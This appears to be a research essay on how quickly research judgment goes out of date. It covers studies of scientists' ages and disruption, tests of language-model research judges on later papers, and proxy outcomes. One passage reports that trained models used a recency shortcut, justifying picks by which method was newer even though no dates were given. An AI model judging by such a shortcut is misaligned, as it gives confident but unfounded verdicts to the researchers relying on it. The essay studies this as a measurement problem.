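In *Age and the Trying Out of New Ideas*, Packalen and Bhattacharya (2019) studied ordinary advances by searching the text of nearly all biomedical papers since 1946 for recently introduced ideas. Younger researchers were more likely to build on these ideas, but the teams most likely to do so combined a young first author with an experienced last author, who usually leads the laboratory. Experience seems to help a team work with new ideas as long as someone on the team is young.

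Neither study measures good judgment directly. Evolution turned out to be right, so accepting it early looks like good judgment, but a scientist who accepts every new theory would have accepted it early too. To test whether older scientists are worse at judging new ideas, a study would also need to measure how often each age group accepted new ideas that failed.

### What happens when an eminent scientist dies

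Leading scientists aren't a random sample, and they choose when to change fields or retire. Azoulay and colleagues avoided much of this problem by studying 452 eminent life scientists in the United States who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active. Their median age was 61, and 41% died suddenly. The researchers used an algorithm that compares keywords and text to identify 3,076 small subfields around papers the deceased scientists had written in their last five years. They compared these with 31,142 similar subfields around eminent scientists who were still alive.

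After a star scientist's death, publications in the subfield by former collaborators fell by about 21% relative to the comparison subfields, while publications by everyone else rose by 8.6%. Non-collaborators published 38% more papers that ranked in the top 1% by long-run citations, but no more papers that ranked in the bottom quarter.

The additional papers came mostly from scientists, not necessarily young, who had published little or nothing in the subfield before. They worked on its central questions, cited more recent research and often cited nothing from the subfield. They also wrote fewer papers elsewhere, so their total output didn't rise. These results show that people without long experience of a subfield could choose successful projects in it. However, these scientists had chosen to enter, and others with poor ideas for the subfield may have stayed away.

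Most of the effect came from stars who died younger, and it was small and uncertain for older stars. If the star's outdated judgment had been holding the subfield back, the effect should have been largest for older stars. It was also larger for more eminent stars, which suggests that outsiders had been reluctant to challenge a dominant figure. But subfields gained most where the star's work had been losing momentum, so outdated judgment may still have contributed.

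In their last five years, only three of the 452 stars sat on funding panels at the National Institutes of Health, and only three edited journals. Their collaborators may have had more control over funding or journals. Among the more eminent stars, publications by non-collaborators rose by about 14% in subfields where few of the star's collaborators had served on these panels, and didn't rise measurably where more had. This is only a correlation, because the subfields may differ in other ways.

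Azoulay and colleagues warn that insiders may keep control where research needs expensive equipment. Frontier AI research needs a lot of computing power, so outsiders with better judgment might find it harder to enter than they did in the life sciences.

### Whether scientists keep up with their fields

The widest comparison across fields is *Aging Scientists and Slowed Advance* (Cui, Wu and Evans, 2022), which followed about a million scientists who had published for at least twenty years and written at least ten papers. On average, the work a scientist cited became about one month older with each year of her career. The table shows five of the study's eleven fields, with the 20-year increase calculated from the yearly figure.

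| Field | Mean reference age at the start of a career | Increase per career year | Increase over 20 years | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 12.7 years | 0.143 years | 2.9 years | 23% |
| Chemistry | 8.8 years | 0.110 years | 2.2 years | 25% |
| Medicine | 8.6 years | 0.045 years | 0.9 years | 11% |
| Biology | 8.4 years | 0.072 years | 1.4 years | 17% |
| Computer science | 7.1 years | 0.096 years | 1.9 years | 27% |

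Mathematics, where old work stays useful longest, has the largest increase in years. Computer science narrowly has the largest increase relative to where its scientists started. The same lag also matters more in a faster field. If heuristics had a half-life of five years in computer science and 20 in mathematics, a computer scientist who fell 1.9 years further behind would lose 23% of a lesson's advantage over guessing, while a mathematician who fell 2.9 years further behind would lose only 9%. These half-lives are assumptions, so the table can't confirm that experience loses value faster in computer science.

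If a scientist stopped reading, the work she cited would get a year older every year. An increase of one month a year means that scientists, on average, keep up with about eleven twelfths of the movement in their fields. This estimate may overstate how far they fall behind, because the regressions for each field don't control for the calendar year. References in most fields were getting older anyway, so a scientist's references could age over her career even if she cited the same mix of work as her youngest colleagues. The estimate may also understate how far scientists fall behind, because the sample leaves out those who stopped publishing before they reached twenty years, and they may include scientists who had fallen badly behind.

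Scientists who moved to new institutions, took up new topics or worked with younger colleagues cited newer work than those who didn't. Those who wrote their most cited paper early in their careers saw their references age faster. Cui and colleagues think early success encourages people to stay with the topic that made their name. Staying could be sensible even for a scientist who knows that a newer topic is more promising. Lack of time may be another cause. Steimer (2026) notes in *New research shows scientific innovation narrows as scientists age*, an account of the later version of this research published in *Science*, that senior scientists spend more time on management and reviewing.

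Evans, a co-author, told Steimer that older scientists "actively fight against" new ideas. The 2022 version found that the proportion of papers with at least one critical citation rose by about 15% over thirty years of a career. But it counted every citation that compared or contrasted two pieces of work as critical, which could include neutral comparisons of results. The later version, *Aging and the Narrowing of Scientific Innovation* by Cui, Lin and colleagues, used a stricter definition and 20,000 hand-labelled citations. Two senior scientists checked 100 of the labels and judged 89% correct. With better labels, we can tell more reliably who criticises whom, but not whether the critics are defending their own work or are right.

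### The dispute over disruptive papers

The *Science* version covered 12.5 million scientists who published between 1960 and 2020. Older scientists were more likely to combine ideas that nobody had connected before, but less likely to write disruptive papers, which replace established ideas with new ones. Among 64,385 scientists with careers of at least forty years, the chance of writing a paper in the most disruptive 10% fell sharply with career age in all seven broad fields, including computer science.

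The disruption index behind these results is

D = (i − j)/(i + j + k),

where i is the number of later papers that cite a paper but none of its references, j is the number that cite both, and k is the number that cite only the references. A paper scores 1 if everyone who builds on it ignores its predecessors. It scores −1 if everyone who cites it also cites them.

Larrègue and Gingras (2026), in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, object that citing habits can produce the same scores. A paper cited by three others scores 0.33 if two of them cite none of its references and the third cites at least one, though nobody would call it a breakthrough. In the *Science* data for 2010, Iraq and Nigeria had the highest shares of papers with positive scores, at 57.5% and 56%, compared with 26.9% for China, whose researchers had careers of similar length. These high shares may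 reflect small research systems or the use of local references instead of international ones.

The *Science* article also used a natural experiment. From 1994, American universities could no longer make professors retire at 70, and the article found that American papers then cited older work than British papers did. If older researchers hold back new ideas, keeping them in their posts should have this effect. But Larrègue and Gingras point out that the difference was statistically significant only in 1998 and 1999, and even then was just 0.3 years or so.

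The age pattern doesn't depend on one formula, however. *Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science* (2025) repeated the analysis with four other citation measures. All four fell with academic age, and the two most closely related to disruption fell most. These measures also rely on citations, so the objection that younger and older scientists simply cite differently still applies.

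Lin, Risha and colleagues (2026), in *The Longevity of Innovation*, tried to separate age from failure to renew one's knowledge. They measured how the number of fields F a scientist had worked in grew with the number of papers N the scientist had written, by fitting the curve F ∼ N^β. The economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon had a β of 0.72, so with ten times as many papers he had worked in about five times as many fields. For a physicist with a β of 0.23, the same increase in papers brought only 1.7 times as many fields.

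Among 87,419 scientists with careers of at least forty years, disruption fell with age for both specialists and generalists. But generalists scored higher throughout, and late in their careers they were about as likely to write a highly disruptive paper as specialists were at the start of theirs. Generalists also tended to cite newer work, which fits the idea that outdated knowledge matters more than age itself. However, they published fewer papers. People who keep changing fields may also have been more original to begin with, and changing fields can affect the disruption index directly if a scientist cites work from her old field that others in the new one rarely cite.

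### Age at the time of a great discovery

A scientific revolution should reduce the value of experience abruptly, because it changes many answers at once. *Age Dynamics in Scientific Creativity* (Jones and Weinberg, 2011) examines the ages at which 525 Nobel laureates did their prizewinning work. Physics laureates did this work at younger ages while quantum mechanics was emerging. The share who did it by age 30 peaked at 31% in 1923, and the share who did it by age 40 peaked at 78% in 1934. By 2000, those shares had fallen to almost zero and 19%, respectively.

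This fits the idea that old lessons suddenly expired, but Jones and Weinberg found two other changes at about the same time. More of the prizewinning physics was theoretical, which people tend to do younger, and physicists finished their training earlier. The revolution may have caused both changes, since students no longer had to master as much of the older physics. Even so, the younger laureates may have succeeded because they could start sooner, rather than because their elders chose badly. Nobel Prizes also leave out failed work, so we don't know how many young physicists backed ideas that turned out to be wrong or unproductive.

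The later rise in age could have happened even if experience had not become more valuable for choosing projects. As knowledge accumulates, scientists need longer to reach the frontier. *Recognizing mid-career productivity* (Jeang, 2008) cites a newspaper account of Jones's data on more than 700 laureates and other leading researchers, according to which the productive part of a career was getting shorter and peaked at about 40. The workforce has also aged. Clancy's *Age and the impact of innovations* reports that the share of American PhD scientists and engineers aged 40 to 55 fell from about half in 1993 to just under 40% in 2019, mostly because more were over 55. When there are more older scientists, they will make more discoveries even if nobody's judgment changes.

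Deep learning would be a good modern test, but no study appears to have measured the ages of its leading contributors or compared newcomers with veterans. The best-known case, the convolutional network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest, was the work of two newcomers and a veteran. Krizhevsky and Sutskever were graduate students, but Hinton was 64 and had worked on neural networks since the 1970s, even while much of the field considered them outdated.

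### Evidence that experience still helps

In *A dataset of publication records for Nobel laureates*, laureates did their prizewinning work at an average age of 37.9 in physics, 41.0 in chemistry and 41.6 in medicine, usually after a decade or more of research. *The effects of aging of scientists on their publication and citation patterns* (2008) cites earlier work by Wray, who found that middle-aged scientists made a disproportionate share of significant discoveries. These findings suggest that lessons don't expire within a few years, because if they did, scientists in their forties and fifties should have little advantage over those who have just finished training.

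*Generational differences in international research collaboration* summarises a study by Gingras and colleagues, which found that researchers' average citation impact declined until about age 50, but that the number of highly cited papers they produced kept rising until they retired. Senior researchers often lead larger groups, so some of those papers may owe more to their younger co-authors' judgment than to their own.

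The clearest evidence comes from researchers who leave their area. In *The Pivot Penalty in Research*, Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025) measured how far each of millions of papers and patents departed from its authors' previous work. The further researchers moved, the less impact their new work had, and this penalty has grown over the past five decades. If experience expired quickly, researchers should lose less and less by leaving it behind. The penalty doesn't contradict the success of outsiders after a star scientist's death, because the subfields they entered had just become more accessible. But it may reflect lost contacts, equipment and reputation as well as lost judgment.

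### Which findings could apply to AI models

The findings that depend on careers apply least to AI models, which have no grants to protect and don't retire. A model may still imitate the habits of people with careers, because it learns from what they wrote.

Scientists' references age slowly because scientists keep reading. Once a model's training stops, its knowledge ages by one year every year, about twelve times as fast as the average scientist's references in Cui and colleagues' data. A search tool can give the model newer work, but the model will still evaluate that work using heuristics from its training.

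Newly trained models also learn from old papers. If a field's literature has grown steadily by 4% a year and engineers train a model on every paper once, half of those papers will be more than 17 years old. If the literature has grown as fast as language-processing papers on arXiv did, half will be less than two years old. Rapid growth therefore makes the training data newer, but the data may be no less outdated if lessons also expire sooner. The model may learn from later papers that a method has been replaced, but not if the replacement came after its training ended.

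Lin and colleagues found that papers citing more fields were less disruptive, and that generalist teams kept their advantage after accounting for this. They attribute the advantage to repeatedly renewing one's knowledge. A model resembles a generalist in that its training data covers many fields, but if they are right, this breadth won't keep its judgment current unless engineers keep updating it. Engineers also have to keep the model from losing knowledge that is still useful, whereas a scientist who changes fields usually retains such knowledge without special effort.

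With AI, MacDonald and Weisbach's argument about retooling applies to the company that develops the model rather than to the model itself. A company that plans to replace a model in three months has little reason to spend much on updating the model's research taste, just as a scientist close to retirement has little reason to learn a new method. But the company can spread the cost of an update over every copy of the model, while each scientist has to retrain separately.

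## Tests of research-judging models on later papers

A model's accuracy on papers published after its training ended should show how quickly its research taste goes out of date. Several groups have run such tests, with results ranging from a slight improvement to a loss of 31 percentage points. But in most of them, the later test also differs from the earlier one in difficulty or subject. The best-matched comparison, from management research, suggests a half-life of about eight years, but it used only 120 test items.

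### Citation judges on papers from 2025

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*. They trained eight language models to predict which of two arXiv papers had more citations. Each model read the papers' titles, abstracts and publication dates, wrote out its reasoning, picked a paper and was rewarded for a correct pick. The training set held 720,341 pairs of papers published through 2024, matched by subject and approximate date. The researchers then tested the models on 1,000 other pairs from the same period and 904 pairs from 2025.

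In the table, the number in each model's name is its size in billions of parameters, and the gains are in points over the same model before this training.

| Base model | Release | Same-period test | 2025 test | Gain, same-period test | Gain, 2025 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | 57.9% | 58.7% | 11.6 | 13.3 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | September 2024 | 61.9% | 66.3% | 56.6 | 42.9 |
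| Qwen2.5 3B | September 2024 | 72.8% | 65.9% | 44.8 | 40.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | September 2024 | 76.6% | 68.8% | 26.4 | 21.7 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | September 2024 | 79.9% | 72.5% | 21.7 | 16.4 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | September 2024 | 81.5% | 73.9% | 18.0 | 14.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | August 2025 | 77.3% | 80.9% | 19.2 | 16.2 |
| Qwen3 30B | July 2025 | 82.7% | 83.1% | 13.0 | 11.4 |

Four of the trained models did worse on the 2025 papers and four did better. Sampling error on each difference is about four points either way, so the drops of seven or eight points are real, but the rises of less than one point could easily be chance. Tong and colleagues emphasise that training still helped every model on the later papers and conclude that the models learned stable preferences. However, training helped seven of the eight models less on the 2025 papers than on the earlier ones.

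These gains don't give a reliable half-life. The same-period test draws on papers from many different years, so no single gap in time separates it from the 2025 test, and the tests also differ in other ways that affect the scores. For Qwen2.5 32B, the gain on the 2025 test was 81% of the gain on the same-period test. If the tests were a year apart, that would mean a half-life of 3.3 years. The same calculation would give 5.3 years for Qwen3 30B and no decay for Llama.

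### Why the two scores are hard to compare

Tong and colleagues showed each pair of papers twice, in opposite orders, and counted an answer as correct only if the model picked the right paper both times. This prevents a model from scoring well by always favouring the first paper, but it also makes the score for guessing depend on how the model guesses. On average, a model that guesses at random each time gets 25%, and one that chooses at random once per pair and picks the same paper both times gets 50%. A model that always picks the first paper gets 0%.

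Before training, Qwen2.5 1.5B scored 5.3% on the same-period test and 23.3% on the 2025 test. The model was identical both times, so the rise can't reflect better taste. It probably answered by position less often on the later pairs. Because the untrained score can differ by 18 points between tests, comparing a trained model with its untrained version only roughly measures its advantage over guessing.

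The pairs also differ between the tests. In both, one paper in each pair had at least twice as many citations as the other. The same-period test also required a lead of at least 32 citations. The 2025 test kept that threshold for computer science and physics, but lowered it to 12 for mathematics and a mixed group of other subjects, because too few of their papers led by that much. Tong and colleagues collected the 2025 papers' citation counts on 22 July 2026, when the papers were between 7 and 19 months old.

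Using young papers could make the test easier or harder. A lead of 32 citations is much more unusual after one year than after ten, so the more cited paper may be easier to spot. But an early lead is a less reliable sign of which paper will do better in the long term, as Church and colleagues found for language processing, so a model that correctly picks that paper will sometimes be marked wrong.

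Among the four Qwen2.5 models that did worse in 2025, accuracy fell by an average of 11.9 points in mathematics, 9.5 in computer science and 2.5 in physics. If lessons expired sooner in faster fields, accuracy should have held up best in mathematics. It probably fell so far there because mathematics had a lower citation threshold, and the 2025 test included only 104 mathematics pairs.

Computer science and physics make a better comparison because they had the same threshold in both tests. The fall was larger in computer science, as the expiry argument predicts. But even before training, the same four models had done slightly worse on the 2025 pairs in computer science and better on those in physics. The gain from training shrank by 8.1 points in computer science and 6.1 in physics, which is too small a difference to show that lessons expired sooner in the faster field.

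The training labels may also contain hindsight. Tong and colleagues collected papers until December 2025, and their prompt tells the model that the date is 10 December 2025. If the citation counts used for training come from about that time, the label on a 2023 paper reflects what researchers were citing in 2025. The model would then have learned from information as recent as the 2025 papers it was tested on, even though those papers were new to it. A model trained at the end of 2024 would not have had that information, so it might have judged the 2025 papers less accurately than this test suggests.

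### Whether fresher base models explain the split

The two Qwen3 models came out in the summer of 2025, about ten months after the Qwen2.5 models, and neither did worse on the 2025 papers. Their training data may have included some of those papers, or early discussion of them, before Tong and colleagues trained them to judge. To check this, they compared the models' accuracy on papers from January to July with that on papers from September to December, which appeared after both models were released.

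Qwen3 4B scored 80.9% on the earlier months and 80.4% on the later ones. Qwen3 30B scored 83.4% and 81.4%. So having seen the test papers can't explain most of their lead over Qwen2.5 32B, which scored 73.9% across the year. But the later months had only 194 pairs, so the true change for Qwen3 30B could be anywhere from a loss of about eight points to a gain of about four.

The check doesn't rule out an advantage from more recent background knowledge. A paper from October 2025 appeared about two months after the Qwen3 models but 13 months after the Qwen2.5 models. Qwen3's training data may have included information about which topics were attracting attention in early 2025, even if it didn't include the paper itself. The models' results before any training in judgment fit this explanation. Both Qwen3 models did better on the 2025 test than on the same-period test, while the four larger Qwen2.5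 models did slightly worse.

Llama doesn't fit, because it is the oldest of the eight models and its accuracy didn't fall. But it was also the weakest judge after training, so its accuracy had less room to fall. Qwen3 also differs from Qwen2.5 in design and general ability. Separating these causes would require versions of one model that differ only in when their background knowledge ends.

Tong and colleagues also trained models to propose follow-up research based on papers from January to July 2025. Three other language models judged the ideas. The larger model's ideas beat those of its untrained version 83.0% of the time on papers from August to December and 81.5% of the time on papers from the training months. This looks stable, but nobody carried out the ideas, and if the judging models used outdated criteria, they might have favored ideas that were outdated in the same way.

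### Forecasting which method will score higher

Benchmark results show whether a method worked more directly than citations, which measure attention. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) gave models a research goal and descriptions of two methods and asked which would score higher on a particular benchmark. They built 11,488 such pairs from the language-processing leaderboards on the now-defunct website Papers with Code. After training on this task, Qwen3 8B was right on 77.1% of the main test pairs, counting only pairs it got right with the methods shown in both orders. GPT-5, which had no training on the task, got 61.1%.

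The main test can't show decay, because Mule and colleagues deliberately gave the training and test sets a similar spread of dates. They built a second test of 705 pairs from papers dated 2024 or later. On these, the trained model's accuracy fell to 45.7%, below the 50% expected from guessing at random once per pair and keeping that guess.

Time may explain little of this 31-point fall. The later pairs came from other fields, such as speech synthesis and predicting molecular properties. They also included methods with nearly equal scores, whereas the main test used only pairs separated by a clear margin. GPT-5's accuracy also fell, by 15 points to 46.0%, even though it had learned nothing from the training set that could expire. This suggests that about half of the trained model's fall came from harder or less familiar questions. The other 16 points could reflect either expired lessons or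 lessons that never applied outside language processing.

The trained models could also have looked worse on later papers because they used a shortcut, favoring the newer method. On pairs with the largest difference in scores, most of them did better when the newer method was the winner. One version justified its choices by saying that a method was more recent, although the descriptions contained no dates. Picking the newer method often works on a leaderboard that covers many years, but it helps much less when all the papers are recent. It also can't help a researcher choose between two untried ideas.

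### Old and new lessons on the same test

A fairer comparison gives the same test to models that learned from lessons of different ages. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) made one such comparison, in management research, in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*. They converted published articles into short pitches without the results, authors or journal, then asked models to identify which of four journal tiers had published each article. The test had 120 pitches, 30 from each tier, all from articles published after June 2025. Random guessing would score 25%.

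Gong and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen3 30B on recent articles and another on articles from 2015 to 2020. The first scored 58.3% and the second 46.7%. Both copies started from the same July 2025 release, so only the training articles differed. Tong and colleagues instead kept the training papers the same and used base models of different ages.

Because both copies took the same test, its difficulty largely cancels out. Let A₁ be the advantage over guessing of the model with recent lessons, A₂ that of the model with older lessons, and g the difference in age between the lessons. With a half-life of h years, A₂/A₁ = 2^(−g/h), which gives

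h = g / log₂(A₁/A₂).

The advantages are 33.3 and 21.7 points, and the lessons are about five years apart, so the advantage has a half-life of 5/log₂(1.54), or about eight years. A lesson would then keep 84% of its advantage after a two-year wait for a verdict. If the field moved ten times faster and the wait stayed the same, the lesson would keep 18%.

This estimate is very uncertain because only 14 correct answers separate the two models. If their errors were independent, the true gap could be anything from zero to about 24 points, and the half-life could be anything from under three years to infinite. A second comparison, which averaged the predictions of two models, showed a similar fall, from 60.8% to 47.5%, but it used the same 120 pitches.

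The older training set was also smaller, with 3,368 articles instead of 4,479. When no rule can predict perfectly, the error due to limited data is taken to be inversely proportional to the square root of the number of examples, so the smaller set would raise that error by about 15%. Even if all of the better model's 41.7% error came from limited data, this would add only 6.4 percentage points, a little over half of the gap. The rest would be due to older lessons or chance.

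The model with older lessons predicted the top tier about 50% too often. Gong and colleagues attribute this to rising standards, since journals now receive more submissions and accept a smaller share, but they conclude that the signs of a good idea have mostly stayed the same.

If they are right, the eight-year estimate may be too short for research taste. A judge who is too generous to every idea will put many in the wrong tier but can still pick the better of two, and choosing what to work on mostly requires comparisons. Gong and colleagues tested one model on head-to-head choices, and it got 84.3% right, but they had trained it on recent articles. Giving the same pairs to a model trained on the older articles would show whether its ability to rank ideas had also decayed.

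Management may also change more slowly than AI research, and a journal's tier shows what editors accepted, which need not be what paid off.

### Accuracy as training recedes

A decay curve needs many training dates and many test dates. Holzinger and Colletti (2026), in *Drift Happens*, built such a grid for three tasks, none of which involves judging research. For each period i, they trained a model on all data up to that period. They then tested it on every period j and recorded the score as M(i, j). Averaging over all models tested the same number of periods after their training ended gives a curve for performance at lag ℓ:

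F(ℓ) = average over i of M(i, i + ℓ).

In one task, models sorted arXiv papers from 2000 to 2025 into seven subjects. The score was the chance that a model would rank a random paper from a subject above a random paper from outside it, so guessing would score 50%. Most types of model scored between 97.2% and 98.1% on papers from the last year of their training data, and about three points lower on papers from later years. Two pretrained models dropped about seven points.

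A loss of three points is about 6% of the advantage over guessing. The average lag in a 26-year grid is nine years, so if decay were steady, the half-life would be roughly a century. Such slow decay makes sense, because a paper about quantum physics is still recognisably about quantum physics after the fashionable topics change. So new vocabulary alone doesn't quickly make a model unable to understand later papers. If a research judge loses much more accuracy over the same period, something else must have changed, such as the right verdicts or how hard they are to predict.

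The estimate of a century may be too high, though. All the models used text representations from pretrained systems, including RoBERTa, released in 2019. A model trained on labels up to 2005 had therefore indirectly learned from text written years later.

Another task shows why a single later test can't establish a decay rate. Models had to tell male from female students in American school portraits taken between 1905 and 2013. A large convolutional network trained on portraits up to 1944 scored 97.1% on that year and averaged 80.2% on later years. The same network trained up to 1978 scored 85.9% on that year and 91.4% on later years. Portraits from 1978 were harder to classify than later ones, and 18 of the 21 models trained up to that year did better on later years. Anyone who tested only the second network would therefore have wrongly concluded that its knowledge improved with age. Tong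 and colleagues' results could be misleading in the same way, because 2025 may have been an unusually easy or difficult year.

Holzinger and Colletti conclude that the most accurate models degrade fastest. On the portraits, this is true in points of accuracy but not in half-life. The large convolutional network lost 13.7 points on average over all training dates, while a much simpler network lost 7.1. But the large network started 42.7 points above guessing and kept 68% of that advantage, whereas the simple one started 19.4 points above and kept 63%. A research judge may likewise lose more points than a weaker one even if its lessons last just as long.

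### How to measure the half-life of research taste

A test that combined Gong and colleagues' comparison with Holzinger and Colletti's grid would measure the decay of research taste much better than any test so far. Researchers would train judges on papers up to 2010, 2012, 2014 and so on, and test each on several later years. They would compare the judges within each test year, so that an easy or difficult year affected all of them equally. If the older judges did worse by a consistent proportion in every test year, the formula for h would give the half-life.

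Each judge should train only on verdicts available when its training period ended. Citing papers have dates, so researchers can reconstruct how many citations a paper had at the end of 2012. They should also count citations over the same span for every paper, such as the first two years, and give every judge the same number of training pairs. Scoring each pair in both orders and averaging the results would fix the guessing score at 50%, since a model that always picks the first paper would be right exactly half the time.

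Detecting a decline in a judge's accuracy takes far fewer test pairs over a long lag than over a short one. Suppose a fresh judge gets 80% right and its advantage over chance (50%) halves every eight years. A judge whose lessons are a year older would lose only 2.5 points, and it would take about 2,100 pairs for that loss to exceed the sampling error, while Tong and colleagues had 904 pairs from 2025. A judge whose lessons are four years older would lose 8.8 points, and about 180 pairs would be enough to detect that.

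Repeating the experiment in slow and fast fields would test whether expiry depends on years or on the amount of research. Language processing and partial differential equations would make a good pair, because arXiv output grew rapidly in the first and slowly in the second. If lessons expire after a fixed number of papers, their half-life in years should have become much shorter in language processing and changed little in partial differential equations. If the half-life stayed the same in both, faster research alone would not make taste expire sooner, which would cast doubt on premise 3 of the expiry argument. The experiment could also show whether lessons learned in one field last longer when applied to another.

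Training judges for ten dates in each of two fields would take the equivalent of only about 160 hours on one A100 graphics chip, since Gong and colleagues needed about eight hours for each field's articles. Finding suitable base models is harder. A 2025 base model has already been trained on text that reflects the success of transformers, so a judge built on it would have that information even if all its training pairs came from before 2017. Using the same base model throughout would still show how quickly the lessons in the training pairs become less useful. To measure how quickly a whole model goes out of date, researchers would also need base models trained only on text from before each date, which takes far more computing than training a judge.

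## Quicker substitutes for long-run outcomes

A laboratory that can't wait two years to learn whether a research direction succeeded can train its models on a proxy outcome, such as the score from a small experiment. Proxies can be wrong, and the link between a proxy and long-run results can expire too. But in a fast-changing field, models can learn more from even a fairly inaccurate proxy than from a true outcome that arrives late, as long as the proxy stays linked to long-run results for longer than the heuristics stay useful.

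### What a proxy must do

In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a criterion for replacing a slow outcome with a quick one. As *On the role of surrogates in the efficient estimation of treatment effects* (2020) explains, a test for no effect on the quick measure must also be a valid test for no effect on the slow outcome. Prentice's formal version requires that once we know the quick measure S, knowing which option A someone chose doesn't help us predict the long-run outcome Y:

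P(Y | S, A) = P(Y | S).

Suppose a laboratory tests a new regulariser and data cleaning separately on a small model to predict which will help a full-size model a year later. Each raises the small model's accuracy by two points, but only data cleaning helps the full-size model. The criterion fails because the two methods have the same early score but different long-run results.

*Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) splits the criterion into two requirements. The option must affect the long-run result only through the proxy, and no unmeasured factor may influence both the proxy and the long-run result. For example, a laboratory with better engineers may get better early scores and final results. If the analysis doesn't account for the engineers' skill, early scores will seem to matter more than they do.

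A single measure rarely carries the whole effect, so the economists Athey, Chetty, Imbens and Kang combine several into a surrogate index. They take older cases with known long-run outcomes and estimate the average outcome for each combination of quick measures S and background facts X:

μ(S, X) = E(Y | S, X).

This index then predicts outcomes for new cases. Suppose that in past projects, each point gained on a small model added 0.5 points at full size, and each point lost on a robustness test subtracted 0.3. A method that gains two points on the small model and loses one on robustness has a predicted benefit of 0.7 points.

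According to *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026), this approach requires three assumptions. First, no unmeasured factor may influence both which option a new case gets and how that case turns out. Random assignment ensures this. Second, Prentice's criterion must hold. Third, the same quick measures must predict the same long-run outcome in the old and new cases.

When these assumptions roughly hold, the index can save a lot of time. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared index-based estimates with 18 months of actual revenue. After the first month, the two were indistinguishable. But a policy chosen to maximise revenue over the first one to six months did not do detectably better than the status quo.

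### How change breaks the link

Rapid research mainly threatens comparability. A laboratory can learn the link only from projects whose long-run outcomes are known, so if those outcomes take two years, its estimate of the link is at least two years old. Suppose larger training runs have meanwhile reduced the value of a point on the small model from 0.5 to 0.1. The method in the example then does slight harm at full size (2 × 0.1 − 0.3 = −0.1), but the index still predicts a benefit (2 × 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.7).

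Online companies face this problem when they use short experiments to predict how a change will affect users in the long run. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the views of 26 experts, mostly from 15 online platforms. The experts agreed that short-run and long-run effects are usually in the same direction. In 95% of 200 Netflix experiments, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months.

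But effects can reverse over time. Facebook randomly chose some users to see posts ranked with fewer quality checks. After a month, these users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active. The experts also warned that an index learned from old notification experiments can become outdated as companies change the kinds of notifications they test.

A proxy can also fail because people start to optimise it. Sigerson and colleagues give the example of a company that finds that activity on day 7 correlates with activity on day 60, then sends users a notification every seven days. Activity on day 7 rises, but it no longer predicts activity on day 60 as it did.

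Only long-run experiments can show whether early results still predict long-run ones, and many companies have too few such experiments. Companies also tend to stop experiments that are clearly going badly, so they have less evidence on whether bad early results predict bad long-run ones. A research laboratory has the same problem if it drops every direction that looks poor at small scale.

### Experiment scores

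The fastest proxy is a score that a computer calculates as soon as an experiment finishes. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how well models choose experiments when they have such a score. It uses eight AI research tasks, such as choosing the best training data for a small language model. The model under test designs experiments and interprets the results, while a second model, the same in every attempt, writes and runs the code. Each attempt gets 40 hours of computing time on one H100 graphics chip.

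Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, at least two per task, and the best attempt on each task set the human baseline. The main measure is the compute multiplier. If the human baseline took 40 hours to reach a score that a model reached in 20, the model's multiplier is 2.

The best of the 20 models, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.30 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored 1.72 and 1.60, but their intervals include 1, so they may be no better than the experts. Since December 2025, the leading models' multiplier has doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before. When feedback is immediate, models can already match or beat experienced researchers at choosing experiments.

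Jaffe and Sherburn also asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from their descriptions and the earlier results in the same run. They divided each error by the typical change in score between successive experiments in that run. Always predicting the last score gives an average error of 0.608, and always predicting the best score so far gives 0.561. After running 24 experiments nine times each, Jaffe and Sherburn estimated that even a perfect predictor would have an error of at least 0.211, because repeating an experiment gives slightly different results.

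The models have closed half the gap between the last-score rule and the noise floor, which implies an error of about 0.41. They have closed about 43% of the gap between the better of the two simple rules and the noise floor. If the trend continues, they will close 90% of the gap from the last-score rule by about October 2030. Predicting a score is even faster than measuring it, but the prediction depends on the model's own heuristics, which can expire.

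TasteVal also provides an unusually reliable proxy. The score that models see during a run and the hidden score that decides the result come from the same kind of data, so the link between them can't drift. In a separate test on four tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the visible score and the details of how they calculated the hidden one. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. Both models built their own test sets to replace the missing score, but Opus 4.5's often predicted the hidden score poorly.

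Even with a reliable score, a model can mistake luck for progress. The strongest human experts first measured how much results varied between identical runs, then ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. If a laboratory trained models on the outcomes of unrepeated runs, it would reward some methods that had only been lucky.

TasteVal doesn't test whether a model can choose a worthwhile problem, and an experiment on a single chip can't show whether a method will work in a large training run. Experiment scores therefore speed up feedback most for the tactical decisions that already had the fastest feedback.

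### Authors' stated next steps

Many papers suggest directions for further work, which a laboratory can collect without running experiments. Trehan and Chopra made 80 pairs of research directions from 19 machine learning papers published between December 2025 and February 2026. Each pair contained a direction that a paper's authors had proposed and a plausible one from a similar paper. Eight models read the first paper's goal and results, then chose between the two directions.

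The models picked the authors' direction in both orders on 45.0% to 67.5% of pairs, compared with 25% for random guessing. They picked the other direction in both orders on 15.0% to 36.2%. On the remaining pairs, their choice depended on the order.

Ten human participants picked the authors' direction in 61.1% of 95 choices, seeing each pair in only one order. Gemini 3 Pro, the model that agreed most with the authors, picked it about 76% of the time, averaged over both orders. The two figures aren't directly comparable because the participants judged only 23 of the 80 pairs.

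Simply choosing the direction more similar to the paper's text would have picked the authors' direction in 80% of the pairs and beaten every model. A model trained on such pairs might therefore learn only to choose the most obvious extension of the current work.

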